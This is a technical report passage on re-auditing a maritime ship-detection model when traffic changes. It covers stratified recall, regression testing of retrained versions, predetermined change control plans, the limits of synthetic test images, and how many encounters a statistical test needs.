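| Ships with sails become common | Test on the new type | Test on boxes around the new type |
| Retrained ship recognition | Full test | Full test with the new boxes |
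| New camera model | Full test | Full test |

### Reusing old results when the weights are the same

If the weights, software and camera are unchanged, the model would draw the same boxes today that it drew in the first audit, so the authority gains nothing by collecting those results again. Only three things can be out of date: how common each stratum is, which strata exist, and which answers are correct.

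As an illustration, suppose the first audit divided ships into three strata by background, and ships with sails have since become a fourth.

| Stratum | Recall | Share at the first audit | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships without sails, open water | 99% | 60% | 40% |
| Ships without sails, coast | 97% | 30% | 30% |
| Ships without sails, container cranes | 94% | 10% | 20% |
| Ships with sails | Unknown | 0% | 10% |

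Overall recall is the average of these recalls, weighted by their shares. At the first audit it was

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.979.

With today's shares, the three familiar strata contribute

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.875.

Ships with sails have to supply the remaining 0.075 to reach 95%. They make up a tenth of the traffic, so the detector can miss one in four of them (a recall of 75%) and still pass.

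For this calculation, the authority only has to count the traffic and test the detector on ships with sails. It can reuse the earlier results for all other ships, but those results are as uncertain as before. If the first audit used 984 ships, only about 99 of them were in front of cranes, so the 94% figure for that group is rough, and it now has twice as much weight in the total.

The example also shows why an overall criterion is too weak. Koch and colleagues want the 95% to hold for all test data from the ODD, which could mean the data as a whole or each part of it. If it means each part, the detector must find 95% of ships with sails, and it would have failed its first audit because it found only 94% of ships in front of cranes. The authority would then have had to ask for a better model, exclude container ports from the ODD, or justify a lower criterion there, perhaps because ships in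 port move slowly.

Setting a separate criterion for each stratum makes later re-audits smaller. If recall is at least 95% in every stratum, no shift in traffic between these strata can push the total below 95%, because the total is a weighted average of the strata. The authority then needs new images only for new strata. With an overall criterion, it has to recalculate the total after every large shift. The detector in the example would fail the overall criterion on a ship that met more than 80% of its traffic in front of cranes and the rest on open water, even if none of that traffic had sails.

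The same reasoning applies to false alarms, where the strata are scenes without ships. If an operator builds a wind farm beside the route, the authority needs images of the turbines with no ship in view.

When the right answers change, people have to relabel the old images, but they don't have to run the model again if the authority saved the model's boxes. Suppose the authority lowers the minimum size of a ship from 20 metres to 10. The old images contain 100 vessels between those sizes, which the evaluators had ignored, and the saved output has boxes around 60 of them. In the fictitious audit, where the detector found 980 of 984 ships, recall becomes 1,040 / 1,084, or 95.9%. The detector still passes overall, but it misses 40% of the smaller vessels. If the authority also saved the boxes that scored below the threshold, it can calculate the results at a lower threshold.

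### When old results expire without retraining

Reusing old results assumes that ships within each stratum still look as they did. That assumption can fail even when the shares don't change, as it did for the yearbook model that was right on 98% of portraits from before 1970. If half of those portraits showed women, the model was right on at least 96% of each gender, so a change in the proportion of men and women alone could not have brought its accuracy below 96%. Yet its accuracy fell to about 80% on later portraits, because hair and clothes had changed within each gender.

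Finer strata would reduce this risk, but each would contain few ships. Five vessel types, four backgrounds, three distances and three kinds of light make 180 combinations, so a test with 984 ships would average between five and six ships per combination. A safeguard that needs less data is to take a small fresh sample from every familiar stratum at each re-audit. If the detector does about as well as before on a stratum's sample, the authority can keep the old result for that stratum. If it does clearly worse, the stratum needs a full test.

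An ageing camera is a more serious problem because it changes the images in all strata at once. Koch and colleagues have the authority feed prepared images into the component, so the audit may never involve a camera that has spent five years at sea. A surveyor could mount a new camera beside the old one for a few days and run the same model on both sets of images. Someone would then check only the ships that the model boxed in one set but not the other. This would not reveal ships missed with both cameras, but it isolates the effect of age. If that effect is large, cleaning the camera or replacing it with a new one of the same type will usually cost less than testing the detector on worse images.

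The model can also give different answers if someone changes the software or hardware that runs it. A new processor or program library may round numbers differently, so with a cutoff of 0.5, a box that scored 0.501 may score 0.499 and disappear from the screen. For such updates, Koch and colleagues let the authority consider whether a simplified procedure is enough.

Here it does make sense to run the old images again. If the boxes and scores match apart from tiny rounding differences, the old results still apply. The comparison needs no labels, so an auditor can add 100,000 recent images with little extra work. But it doesn't test whether a slower computer can keep up with 15 images a second at sea. It also can't show the effect of an update inside the camera, because the stored images have already been through the old camera software.

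The authority also needs to know that a ship is running the approved version. In their template for arguing that a change is safe, Bloomfield and colleagues separate whether the agreed change is adequate from whether it was implemented and deployed correctly. A surveyor could check the version by running a few dozen stored images on the ship's own computer and comparing the boxes with those on file.

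### What retraining invalidates

When the manufacturer retrains the model, the function h changes, so its output on any image may change. Koch and colleagues therefore require the full earlier performance to be proven again for a new model.

Even repeating the same training can change the results, as it did with the yearbook models. Training on new data adds the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A detector retrained mainly on ships with sails might get worse at finding tugs.

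A regression test compares both versions on the same images to find such losses. The most useful result is the number of newly broken cases, the ships that the old version found and the new one misses. An overall figure can hide them. In the following invented example, a manufacturer has retrained the detector to recognize sails, and the authority tests it on the 984 ships from the first audit.

| Background | Ships | Old misses | Fixed | Newly broken | New misses | Old recall | New recall |
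|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 590 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Coast | 295 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Container cranes | 99 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| All | 984 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 97.9% | 98.2% |

Overall recall has risen, but the new version misses twice as many ships in front of cranes as the old one did. Chance could explain some of this. Eight ships in that stratum had a different result under the new version: seven went from found to missed, and one went from missed to found. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that bad would occur about 3.5% of the time in any one stratum, and more often in at least one of three. The split is still reason enough to look at the seven images and collect more like them before approving the version.

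Running a new version on the old labelled images takes little time, so the authority has little reason to omit any of this test. Collecting and labelling new images is more expensive, but the authority needs them too, because the old ones show traffic as it was at the first audit. It should also be careful about giving the manufacturer the seven images, since the manufacturer may train the next version on them, and they would then no longer be a fair test.

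### Transfer assurance

A safety case contains much more than test results, and rebuilding all of it after each retraining is slow. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the parts that a change does not affect. The proposal builds on AMLAS, a University of York method that produces a safety case in six stages, from safety requirements through data and training to deployment. According to the paper, current practice would require people to repeat the whole process after retraining, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the model.

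In their process, engineers go through the safety case during the original development, note the assumptions that could become false, and set up a monitor for each. For a speech recognizer trained on adult voices, a monitor would check whether the speaker is an adult. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects and record their reasoning in a change impact report. The researchers do not expect a program to do this, since it requires understanding why the monitor exists.

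The report may show that the model can stay as it is. An operator could keep the system away from the situations that caused the alarm, and the engineers would narrow the safety case to match. If the model needs retraining, the engineers plan the retraining and the new assurance work together. They might use transfer learning, which keeps most layers fixed and trains the rest on new data. When a new subclass appears, for instance, they would have to justify the new images and labels, but might not have to justify the old data or the frozen layers again.

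For a ship detector, this could save much paperwork but very little testing. Given an image x, the detector computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the frozen layers and g is the final layers. After retraining, it computes g′(φ(x)). The frozen layers produce the same features from an old image as before, but the new final layers can turn them into different boxes. The evidence about how developers collected the old data and trained φ therefore carries over, but the old recall figures do not carry over for any stratum.

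The proposal also requires knowledge of the network's structure and training, whereas the authority in Koch and colleagues' procedure treats the product as a black box. The manufacturer could use transfer assurance internally, but the authority could not check the argument unless the manufacturer disclosed more. Picardi and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally. They also note that engineers lack guidance on when to collect new data, when to relabel old data by subclass, and when to restrict use instead.

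A manufacturer could preserve the old detections by leaving the frozen detector in place and adding a second one for ships with sails. If the product displays every box that either detector draws, recall on familiar ships cannot fall. False alarms can rise, so the authority would have to test for them in all strata, along with the computer's speed. It would also have to check that the product removes duplicate boxes without deleting a neighbouring ship's box.

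### Approving changes in advance

American medical device rules allow the regulator to approve a retrained model before it exists. The manufacturer describes future modifications in a predetermined change control plan, which is part of its application, and the regulator reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each modification without a new application. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025; dated 18 August by the National Law Review), recommends that a plan include the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

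Under FDA's December 2024 guidance of the same title, which the current version replaced, a plan should contain a limited number of specific modifications, each linked to a test with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. A manufacturer that makes a listed modification without following the agreed methods, or whose result misses a criterion, will probably need to submit a new application before releasing the new version.

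For the bearing sensor, a plan could allow one retraining a year on images of new vessel types. To pass, a retrained version might need a recall of at least 95% in every stratum and be clearly worse than the previous version in none. The version in the regression example would fail on ships in front of cranes, despite its better overall recall. To keep the test independent, the authority could hold the test images and run each new version on them itself.

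These plans make updates easier but do not require them. Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer that never makes its planned modifications has not deviated from the plan, so a device with an approved retraining plan can continue to drift. A maritime authority could avoid this by linking the plan to a trigger, so that when ships with sails reach 1% of encounters, the manufacturer must either update the detector under the plan or undergo a re-audit.

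When a model has been updated several times, an auditor has to choose which earlier version to compare it with. On the most common American route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that earlier device has a plan, the 2024 guidance requires a comparison with the version that FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application. This is a good rule for ship detectors as well, because if each version's recall only had to stay within half a percentage point of the previous version's, six updates could lower recall by three points without breaking the limit.

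Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. For 72% of those plans, the researchers found all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They call the low use a possible missed opportunity and conclude that unidentified barriers remain. The figures do not show whether devices with plans perform better.

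Regulators are nevertheless extending the idea. The international forum of medical device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists a final version of FDA's guidance for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities for 2026. The EU AI Act allows for something similar, since its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the provider planned for in the original assessment.

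### Updating often or staying frozen

The case for frequent updates is that a frozen detector will keep missing the same new ships as long as it is in service. Goodman and colleagues argue that the US Navy's software has to adapt because the environment where it is used necessarily differs from the one where it was trained. The face recognition tests somewhat support this view, since the newer algorithms were better on average at recognizing masked faces.

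Goodman and colleagues also tested retraining during use, with classifiers that had learned digits rotated by up to 20°. When the rotation increased by 10° at each step, retraining made no significant difference. In another series, which they describe as slower, retraining kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. But the steps in that series were between 5° and 20°, so the results don't show how fast a change retraining can keep up with. Each result averages only three runs. The system also added images it had labeled itself to its training data, and the researchers warn that wrong labels can lower performance.

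Their safeguards are more useful here than their accuracy figures. Each model has a reserved set of weights and a second set that keeps learning. The second set replaces the first only if it meets the safety and performance standards, and a human supervisor can make the final decision. A monitor also checks the system on a retained test set to detect forgetting. A ship could use the same arrangement without any learning on board, by running the manufacturer's next version in the background for some months while the officer sees only the approved version's output.

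The main argument for staying frozen is that an update can do more harm than good while the new ships are still rare. Let w be the new type's share of encounters, g the reduction in its miss rate, and b the increase in the miss rate on all other ships. The update reduces the total number of misses only if

w · g > (1 − w) · b.

Suppose retraining lowers the miss rate on ships with sails from 30% to 5%. If these ships make up 5% of encounters, the update reduces total misses as long as the miss rate on other ships rises by less than 1.3 percentage points, or about 13 ships in a test with 984 of them. If ships with sails make up 1% of encounters, the limit is 0.25 points, or two to three ships, and a test of that size can't reliably detect a loss that small. The authority could then approve an update that increases total misses. It may still prefer the update because the people on ships with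 sails face by far the highest risk, but it should make that choice knowingly.

Frequent updates also leave less time to learn about each version. A fleet of 200 ships produces four times as much evidence about a detector that stays in service for a year as about one replaced every three months. The assumed re-audit timetable allows six months to collect and label new images, so a detector with quarterly updates would be two versions out of date by the time labelling ends. Crews also have to relearn which vessels the detector tends to miss with each update.

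For equipment that helps to prevent collisions, a sensible default would be to collect improvements and release them together at the scheduled re-audit, perhaps once a year. Urgent faults would be an exception. If a detector misses most vessels of a type that has suddenly become common on the route, it is hard to justify waiting ten months for the next release. The authority could require an interim update, tested on all the old images and a smaller set of new ones, and restrict the detector's use until the full re-audit.

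## What evidence a re-audit needs

An interim test and a full re-audit both need images of ships with correct boxes, and enough ships for a meaningful result. More images don't make up for unsuitable ones, so the authority should decide where to get its images before deciding how many it needs. There are four possible sources.

| Source | What a good result can show | Where the labels come from | How to check that the manufacturer did not train on the images |
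|---|---|---|---|
| Recent images from service | Recall on current traffic with the camera as it is | People, helped by later images, AIS and radar | Compare the recording date with the date of the frozen weights |
| Commissioned recordings | Recall on chosen ships and conditions | People, helped by notes from the recording boat | Keep the images away from the manufacturer |
| Augmented images | The effect of one change, such as blur | The original image's labels, adjusted by a program | Check the original images |
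| Synthetic images | At most that no weakness appeared | The program that drew the scene, or people | Ask which image generators the manufacturer used |

### Images of real ships

Images recorded in service show current traffic, light and weather through a lens that has spent years at sea. Estimating recall from them requires a random sample. A folder of near-collisions and low-confidence detections is useful to the manufacturer, but it contains too many difficult cases to represent the ship's ordinary traffic.

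People then have to label the images, which Adel and colleagues note is prone to error. They recommend comparing the labels with the truth where it is known, and otherwise measuring how much different labellers agree. Errors matter most when the labellers overlook the same ships as the detector. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 ships, and the labellers overlook 10 of those 20. Measured recall is then 980 / 990, or 99.0%, although true recall is 98.0%. Labellers should therefore not see the detector's boxes, even though starting from them would save time.

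Later images can help a labeller identify objects in difficult earlier ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes judging a car's safety monitor by what the recordings show happened next. Similarly, a smudge at two nautical miles may be an obvious tanker at 500 metres, and a labeller can trace it back through the recording. Some of the earliest images will then have a "ship" label that nobody could have given from the image alone. The labeller should mark these so that the authority can apply its minimum size consistently.

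Commissioned recordings are better for rare ships. The authority can send a boat with the same type of camera to a port where ships with sails call. It can then measure the detector's recall on those ships, but not how often other vessels meet them. A few days of recording also cover only a few kinds of weather. A new camera has a clean lens, but borrowing one that has been in service for some years would solve that problem.

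### Keeping test images out of training

For an unaltered model, it is easy to establish that recent test images are independent of its training data, because a detector whose weights date from 2026 cannot have trained on an image from 2031. Dates cannot establish this for a retrained version, since operators may legitimately have sent the manufacturer their recent images. An operator should therefore set aside a random sample of its recordings and give it only to the authority.

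Koch and colleagues make the authority responsible for ensuring that the test data is independent of the training data. If the manufacturer names public data sets it trained on, the authority must avoid them, and it can avoid open-access sets altogether. This depends on the manufacturer knowing what data it used. If it built the detector on somebody else's pretrained encoder, it may have no list of the encoder's training images, and any picture that was ever on the internet may have been among them.

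Two different images can also be nearly the same. If the manufacturer trained the model on an image of a ferry at its berth on Monday, a test image of that ferry on Tuesday is hardly new. The authority could ask for a list of the ships, places and dates in the training data and calculate recall separately for ships that are not on it. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), by the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, separates the developers' training and test data from "verification data" for independent assurance. But it allows the sets to overlap, which seems too lenient for a safety approval.

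Koch and colleagues' procedure could leak test data, because the authority shows the manufacturer samples before the audit so that the manufacturer can compare them with its expectations. This is a sensible way to catch misunderstandings, such as the wrong image format, but the authority should leave those samples out of the test. It also should not drop a type of ship merely because the manufacturer finds it unexpected.

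### Augmented images

Augmentation alters existing images, for instance by mirroring them or pasting in objects. A program can mirror the boxes along with the image, so nobody has to label the new image by hand. Adel and colleagues want augmented images to represent real conditions. The bearing sensor has a roll limit of 5°, so it is reasonable to tilt an image by 4° but not by 40°.

Augmentation is useful because it keeps everything the same except the chosen change, as with the digital face masks. But it does not add ships, so ten altered versions of each of 100 images still show 100 encounters. If the originals were in the training data, the copies in effect were too.

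Koch and colleagues assume that testing with an augmented set is more effective than testing with purely real or purely synthetic data. They base this on a finding that training with augmented data improved models more than training with purely synthetic data did. This is weak support for a claim about testing, because variety helps a model learn, but a test of recall needs images that resemble those at sea, in similar proportions.

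### Synthetic ships

Koch and colleagues consider generating data a promising way to obtain test images because the manufacturer has not used the images, generation can produce far more of them than other sources can, and they can come with the right answers.

A game engine can label its images correctly because the program places every ship and knows its position. DALL-E 2, an image generator, turns a line of text into a picture without boxes marking the ships, so people would have to label them. The number of images is also a poor measure of variety, since even a million pictures contain only the ship designs that the generator can draw. Few ships had sails when DALL-E 2 appeared, so it can have learned very little about ships with sails.

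One of the three sample prompts asks for ships during a storm, but the bearing sensor's domain is clear visibility and little roll, so most of those images would fall outside it. None of the prompts specifies a lens or a distance, although Koch and colleagues want the audit to use the same image technology as the product.

*A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) tested a detector of assembly parts that had trained only on synthetic images. Its recall was 98.54% on synthetic test images but 75.49% on 53,569 real ones, while its precision fell only from 99.46% to 97.38%. An auditor who saw only the synthetic results would have approved a detector that missed about a quarter of real objects.

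That detector was trained on synthetic images. A detector trained on photographs might do worse on generated images of ships than on real ones, and an auditor could then reject a good product. Synthetic tests can therefore overstate or understate a detector's performance on real images, and the size of the error is unknown until someone tests the detector on real images.

There is also evidence that the gap can be small. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a detector trained on generated copies of real driving scenes reached a mean average precision of 33.94, about 90% of the 37.59 reached by one trained on the scenes themselves. Training on plain simulator images gave only 6.86, so the quality of the generator matters a great deal. But each copy started from a real recording, and an authority has no such recordings for a new type of ship. The experiment also concerned training,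 and images that are good enough to train on may still give the wrong miss rate in a test.

A realistic appearance is not enough either. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared real road images with counterparts from ten generators, using three frozen models that predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, a program searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels indicate which parts of the image the model relied on.

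A model could give the right output on a realistic generated image while relying on different parts of it than it would in a real image. Across the generators, images that looked more like the real ones or produced closer outputs did not reliably lead the model to use the same evidence. A ship detector might likewise find generated ships by a clean outline that real ships lack. The researchers limit their claims to this one benchmark, and none of the three models draws boxes around objects. Their search also follows the network's gradients, which the authority can't do if it treats the product as a black box.

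Researchers who work with synthetic ship data are careful about what they claim. *Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025) used synthetic images to train a ship detector but tested it only on real ones, to keep the assessment fair. *Synthetic-to-Real Domain Bridging for Single-View 3D Reconstruction of Ships for Maritime Monitoring* (2026) reports good accuracy on synthetic data and plausible results on real photos. It gives no accuracy figure for the photos because nobody had measured the real ships' shapes.

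Synthetic images are more useful for finding weaknesses. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, describes them as a probe that allows controlled experiments. An authority could generate the same 100 scenes with and without sails on the ship. If the detector finds 97 ships without sails and 60 with them, the authority has good reason to send out a boat and film real ships with sails. If it finds 97 both times, the authority has learned much less. Generated ships should not count towards the number of ships that a re-audit needs to demonstrate recall.

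### How many ships are enough

Suppose the detector finds every ship in a test with n independent encounters. A detector with a true recall of c would do this with probability cⁿ, and a worse one with a lower probability. If the authority wants a detector at or below the criterion c to pass with a probability of at most α, it needs

cⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln c.

With c = 95% and α = 5%, the result is 58.4, so the test needs 59 encounters. With c = 99%, it needs 299. The required number is approximately 3 / (1 − c).

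Statisticians say that passing such a test shows a recall of at least 95% "with 95% confidence". This means that a detector with a lower recall would pass at most 5% of the time, not that this detector has a 95% chance of meeting the threshold.

A test that allows no misses is hard on good detectors. One with a true recall of 98% would find all 59 ships only 30% of the time. To allow up to k misses, the authority adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k misses:

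Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · (1 − c)ⁱ · cⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. The authority uses the smallest n that satisfies the inequality.

| Misses allowed | Encounters to show 95% recall | Encounters to show 99% recall | Chance that a detector with 98% recall passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 63% |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 92% |

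A manufacturer with a good detector therefore has reason to want a larger test. But the authority must fix the size in advance. If it starts with 59 encounters, sees one miss and extends the test to 93, a detector with exactly 95% recall has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

In the fictitious audit, the detector missed 4 of 984 ships. With four misses, 913 encounters are enough to show 99% recall, so if the encounters were independent, the result would have supported a much stronger claim than the 95% on the data sheet.

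*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, attaches to the formula for a test with no misses. The test cases must be independent, number more than 100, and occur as often as they do in real use. The tester must be able to detect any failure, and none may occur. A test with 59 ships would be too small under that standard.

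At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the computer that shuts down the reactor went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. In contrast, consecutive camera images usually show the same ship.

### Why video frames do not count separately

At 15 images a second, 59 images span about four seconds. If a detector finds the same tanker in all of them, the authority has learned only that the detector can find that tanker from that angle in that light. The 59 images count as one encounter, so the authority still needs 58 more encounters.

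Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. If a test has N images in groups of m, and images in the same group have a correlation ρ in whether the detector succeeds, then the test is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Suppose an operator films 20 ships for one minute each, which gives 18,000 images in groups of 900. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 40 independent images. Filming each ship for an hour would still give only about 40, whereas filming 20 more ships would double the figure.

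Counting encounters is simpler. The authority scores each encounter with a ship as a success or a miss, using a rule it fixed beforehand. For example, the rule might require the detector to draw a correct box in at least 80% of the images taken while the ship is between two nautical miles and one away. The rule should reflect how much warning an officer needs.

Separate encounters can still be related. The same ferry may pass every morning, and all the ships seen on a hazy afternoon share the same poor light. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this approach to a nuclear protection system. With such doubts included, confidence stays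 the same for some prior beliefs, however many tests succeed. It is easier to spread the encounters over many ships, days and places than to argue about correlations afterwards.

### The price of rare ships

If the criterion applies to each stratum, each stratum needs its own sample. With no misses allowed, four strata need 4 × 59 = 236 encounters, but even a detector with 99% recall would pass all four tests only 9% of the time. Using 153 encounters per stratum and allowing up to three misses in each raises that detector's chance of passing all four to 75%.

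For a rare type of ship, most of the effort goes into finding examples. If ships with sails make up 1% of traffic, a random sample needs about 5,900 encounters to include 59 of them. A ship that meets 1,000 vessels a month would take six months to collect those 59, or almost five years if ships with sails made up 0.1% of traffic.

A targeted search is much faster. The wind-assisted fleet is small enough to list by name, and these ships broadcast their names by AIS, so a program can save images whenever one comes near. Selecting images by AIS signal avoids favouring ships that the detector finds. To calculate overall recall, the authority must then weight the results for each ship type by its real share of traffic.

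Suppose, using invented figures, that a recording boat costs €3,000 a day and meets two ships with sails each day. Finding 59 of these ships would cost about €90,000, and finding 153 about €230,000. An operator with 200 ships could collect the same images over a few weeks, paying only to label them. This is a strong reason to require operators to save images of listed ships.

There may also be too few ships. In June 2026, 59 different ships with sails would have been more than half the world's total, and there were fewer than 153 in all. Seeing the same ship again in different light adds some information, but it doesn't show how the detector handles other designs. The authority could then report a weaker result. For example, if the detector finds all of twenty different ships, its recall is at least 86% with 95% confidence.

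*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives a way to choose the next tests so that they most reduce the estimated failure rate. After t tests of a class without failure, it estimates the class's failure probability as 1 / (2 + t) and multiplies this by the class's share of use. An untested type of ship that makes up 10% of traffic therefore adds 5 percentage points to the estimated miss rate. Eighteen successful encounters with that type reduce its contribution to 0.5 points. By comparison, 18 successful encounters with a type that makes up 40% of traffic and already has 600 successes would reduce the estimate by about 0.002 points.

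### Years of service without an accident

Five years at sea without an accident is very little evidence of a sensor's recall. If only one miss in 1,000 leads to a near-collision, a detector that misses three ships a year has a 98.5% chance of going five years without a near-collision, which is almost the same chance as for a detector that misses nothing.

The officer on watch sees most of the ships that the detector misses, so those failures go unrecorded. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists as a usual assumption that a test reports every failure. An accident log falls far short of this. Even where accidents are the right measure, the record must be very long. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by RAND, an American research organization, that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a fatality rate of about one per 100 million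 miles.

Service becomes better evidence if someone has compared the detector's output with the ships actually present. The difficulty then is that the environment has changed since. Bishop and Povyakalo give a formula for this situation. Let nᵢ be the number of earlier tests in class i, all without failure, and pᵢ that class's share of use now. With confidence 1 − α, the overall failure probability is at most

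max(pᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1 / α).

The class with the fewest tests relative to its present share has the largest pᵢ / nᵢ, and this class alone determines the limit. The result assumes that the tests are independent, that the tester noticed every failure, and that the failure probability within each class has not changed.

In one numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests without failure, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. One of its five classes had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class grows to 10.2% of use, the formula gives a limit of 5.1%, and the 3,000 old tests provide only as much evidence as about 59 tests drawn from the new mix. An exact calculation gives a limit of 4.0%. For a ship detector, the recall that the evidence supports would drop from 99.9% to 96.0%, even with no observed misses.

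Extra tests of rare classes protect against this. Adding 300 successful tests in the rare class, a 10% increase in testing, lowers the worst-case limit from 4.0% to 0.22%. If a class hasn't been tested, its whole share of traffic has to count as possible failures, so if an untested class makes up 10% of traffic, no one can claim that the detector's recall is above 90%.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the classes have not changed. An authority that reuses old results by stratum relies on the same assumption. If cargo ships gradually acquire sails, the formula still gives the old limit, even though that limit may no longer hold.

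Other researchers start from an assessor's beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death after moving from one city to another, if the assessor is fairly sure the new city is no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to an unaltered car that has driven in winter and now drives in summer. Their method covers every prior distribution that fits a few stated beliefs and reports the lowest confidence any of them gives.

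In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, and 80% confident for each season that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Another 1,000 scenarios without failure from the previous winter raise it to about 89.9%, the same increase that roughly 120 more summer scenarios without failure would give.

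Under these beliefs, eight units of old evidence therefore count for about as much as one unit of new evidence, and beyond a certain point more old evidence hardly helps. But the 90% confidence that nothing has got worse rests on summer having fewer adverse scenarios (9% of the total, compared with 14% in winter). A re-audit for drift usually starts from the suspicion that the new traffic is harder than the old. An owner who moves a ship from a busy strait to the open ocean might use this argument, but one whose route has filled with unfamiliar ships could not honestly claim that confidence.

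*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) lets the failure rate vary with driving conditions and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain too. This is closer to a ship's situation, but it requires a record of the conditions in each encounter.

### Using the same test images again

Koch and colleagues recommend that the authority store its test data in a structured database and reuse it for similar products. Reuse saves money and makes results comparable, but it also gradually makes the test less reliable, because each result gives the manufacturer some information about the images.

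Suppose a manufacturer submits ten versions of a detector, each with a true recall of exactly 95%, to the test that requires detecting all 59 ships. Each version has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be 39%. The real figure would be lower because versions of the same detector tend to miss the same ships. However, a manufacturer can raise it again by adjusting each version in response to the last result. The authority should count the versions it tests and limit the number of attempts on one set of images.

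At each re-audit, the authority could test the model on half old images and half new ones. If a retrained version finds 99% of ships in the old images and 96% in the new ones, it may have become tuned to the old images, or ships may have become harder to find. Running the original frozen version on both halves helps distinguish these explanations. If its recall also falls by three points, the new images are probably harder. If it does equally well on both halves, the retrained version probably scored higher on the old images because it was tuned to them.

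After the test, the authority can give the manufacturer the number of misses in each stratum without releasing the images. If it has to release an image to explain a failure, it should replace that image before the next test.

### Whether the old criterion still fits

A detector can still meet its old criterion after the danger has grown. If a ship meets 1,000 vessels a month, a detector with 95% recall misses 50 of them. If traffic doubles, it misses 100 at the same recall. To keep the number at 50, the criterion would have to rise to 97.5%, and a test without misses would need 119 encounters instead of 59 to show that the detector meets it.

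How the output is used matters even more. The 95% may have been adequate when an officer looked at the screen now and then. If the owner has since connected the data stream to an autopilot, the detector serves a different purpose under the same certificate. Faster ships have a similar effect, because even a detector that finds every vessel at one nautical mile may then find them too late.

The authority should therefore ask at each re-audit how many ships the crew meets, who or what relies on the boxes, and how much time remains after a detection. It should ask these questions before seeing the new results, since a criterion chosen afterwards tends to be one the product meets. It should also report the result against the old criterion, so that a stricter standard doesn't look like a decline in the detector.

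### What the audit record should contain

A later auditor can build on a result only if the record makes it possible to repeat the test and recalculate the figures.

| Record | Use at the next audit |
|---|---|
| Model version, threshold, camera and software | Confirms what the authority tested |
| Images with date, place, ship and source | Shows which traffic the test covered and how old it is |
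| Rules for choosing and labelling images, including minimum size | Lets others collect comparable images |
| Result of every encounter, with all boxes and scores | Allows new strata, weights and thresholds |
| Number of versions tested and who has seen the images | Shows how far the test set has lost its independence |
| Criterion, with the reasons for it | Shows whether those reasons still hold |

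A re-audit needs separate counts of misses and false alarms. A record of five errors in 1,250 cases could mean four missed ships and one false alarm, or one missed ship and four false alarms. Salako and Muhammad studied claims based on records that omit this distinction and found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Ideally, they would log the software version, input and operating conditions for each decision, then establish whether any error was a false alarm or a miss.

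Limited storage is a poor reason to keep less evidence. Uncompressed images from 984 encounters, one from each, take about 15 gigabytes in total, which fits on a cheap memory stick. For synthetic scenes, Koch and colleagues suggest saving only the commands that generate them. This works only if the authority also keeps the generator, because a newer version may draw different ships from the same commands.

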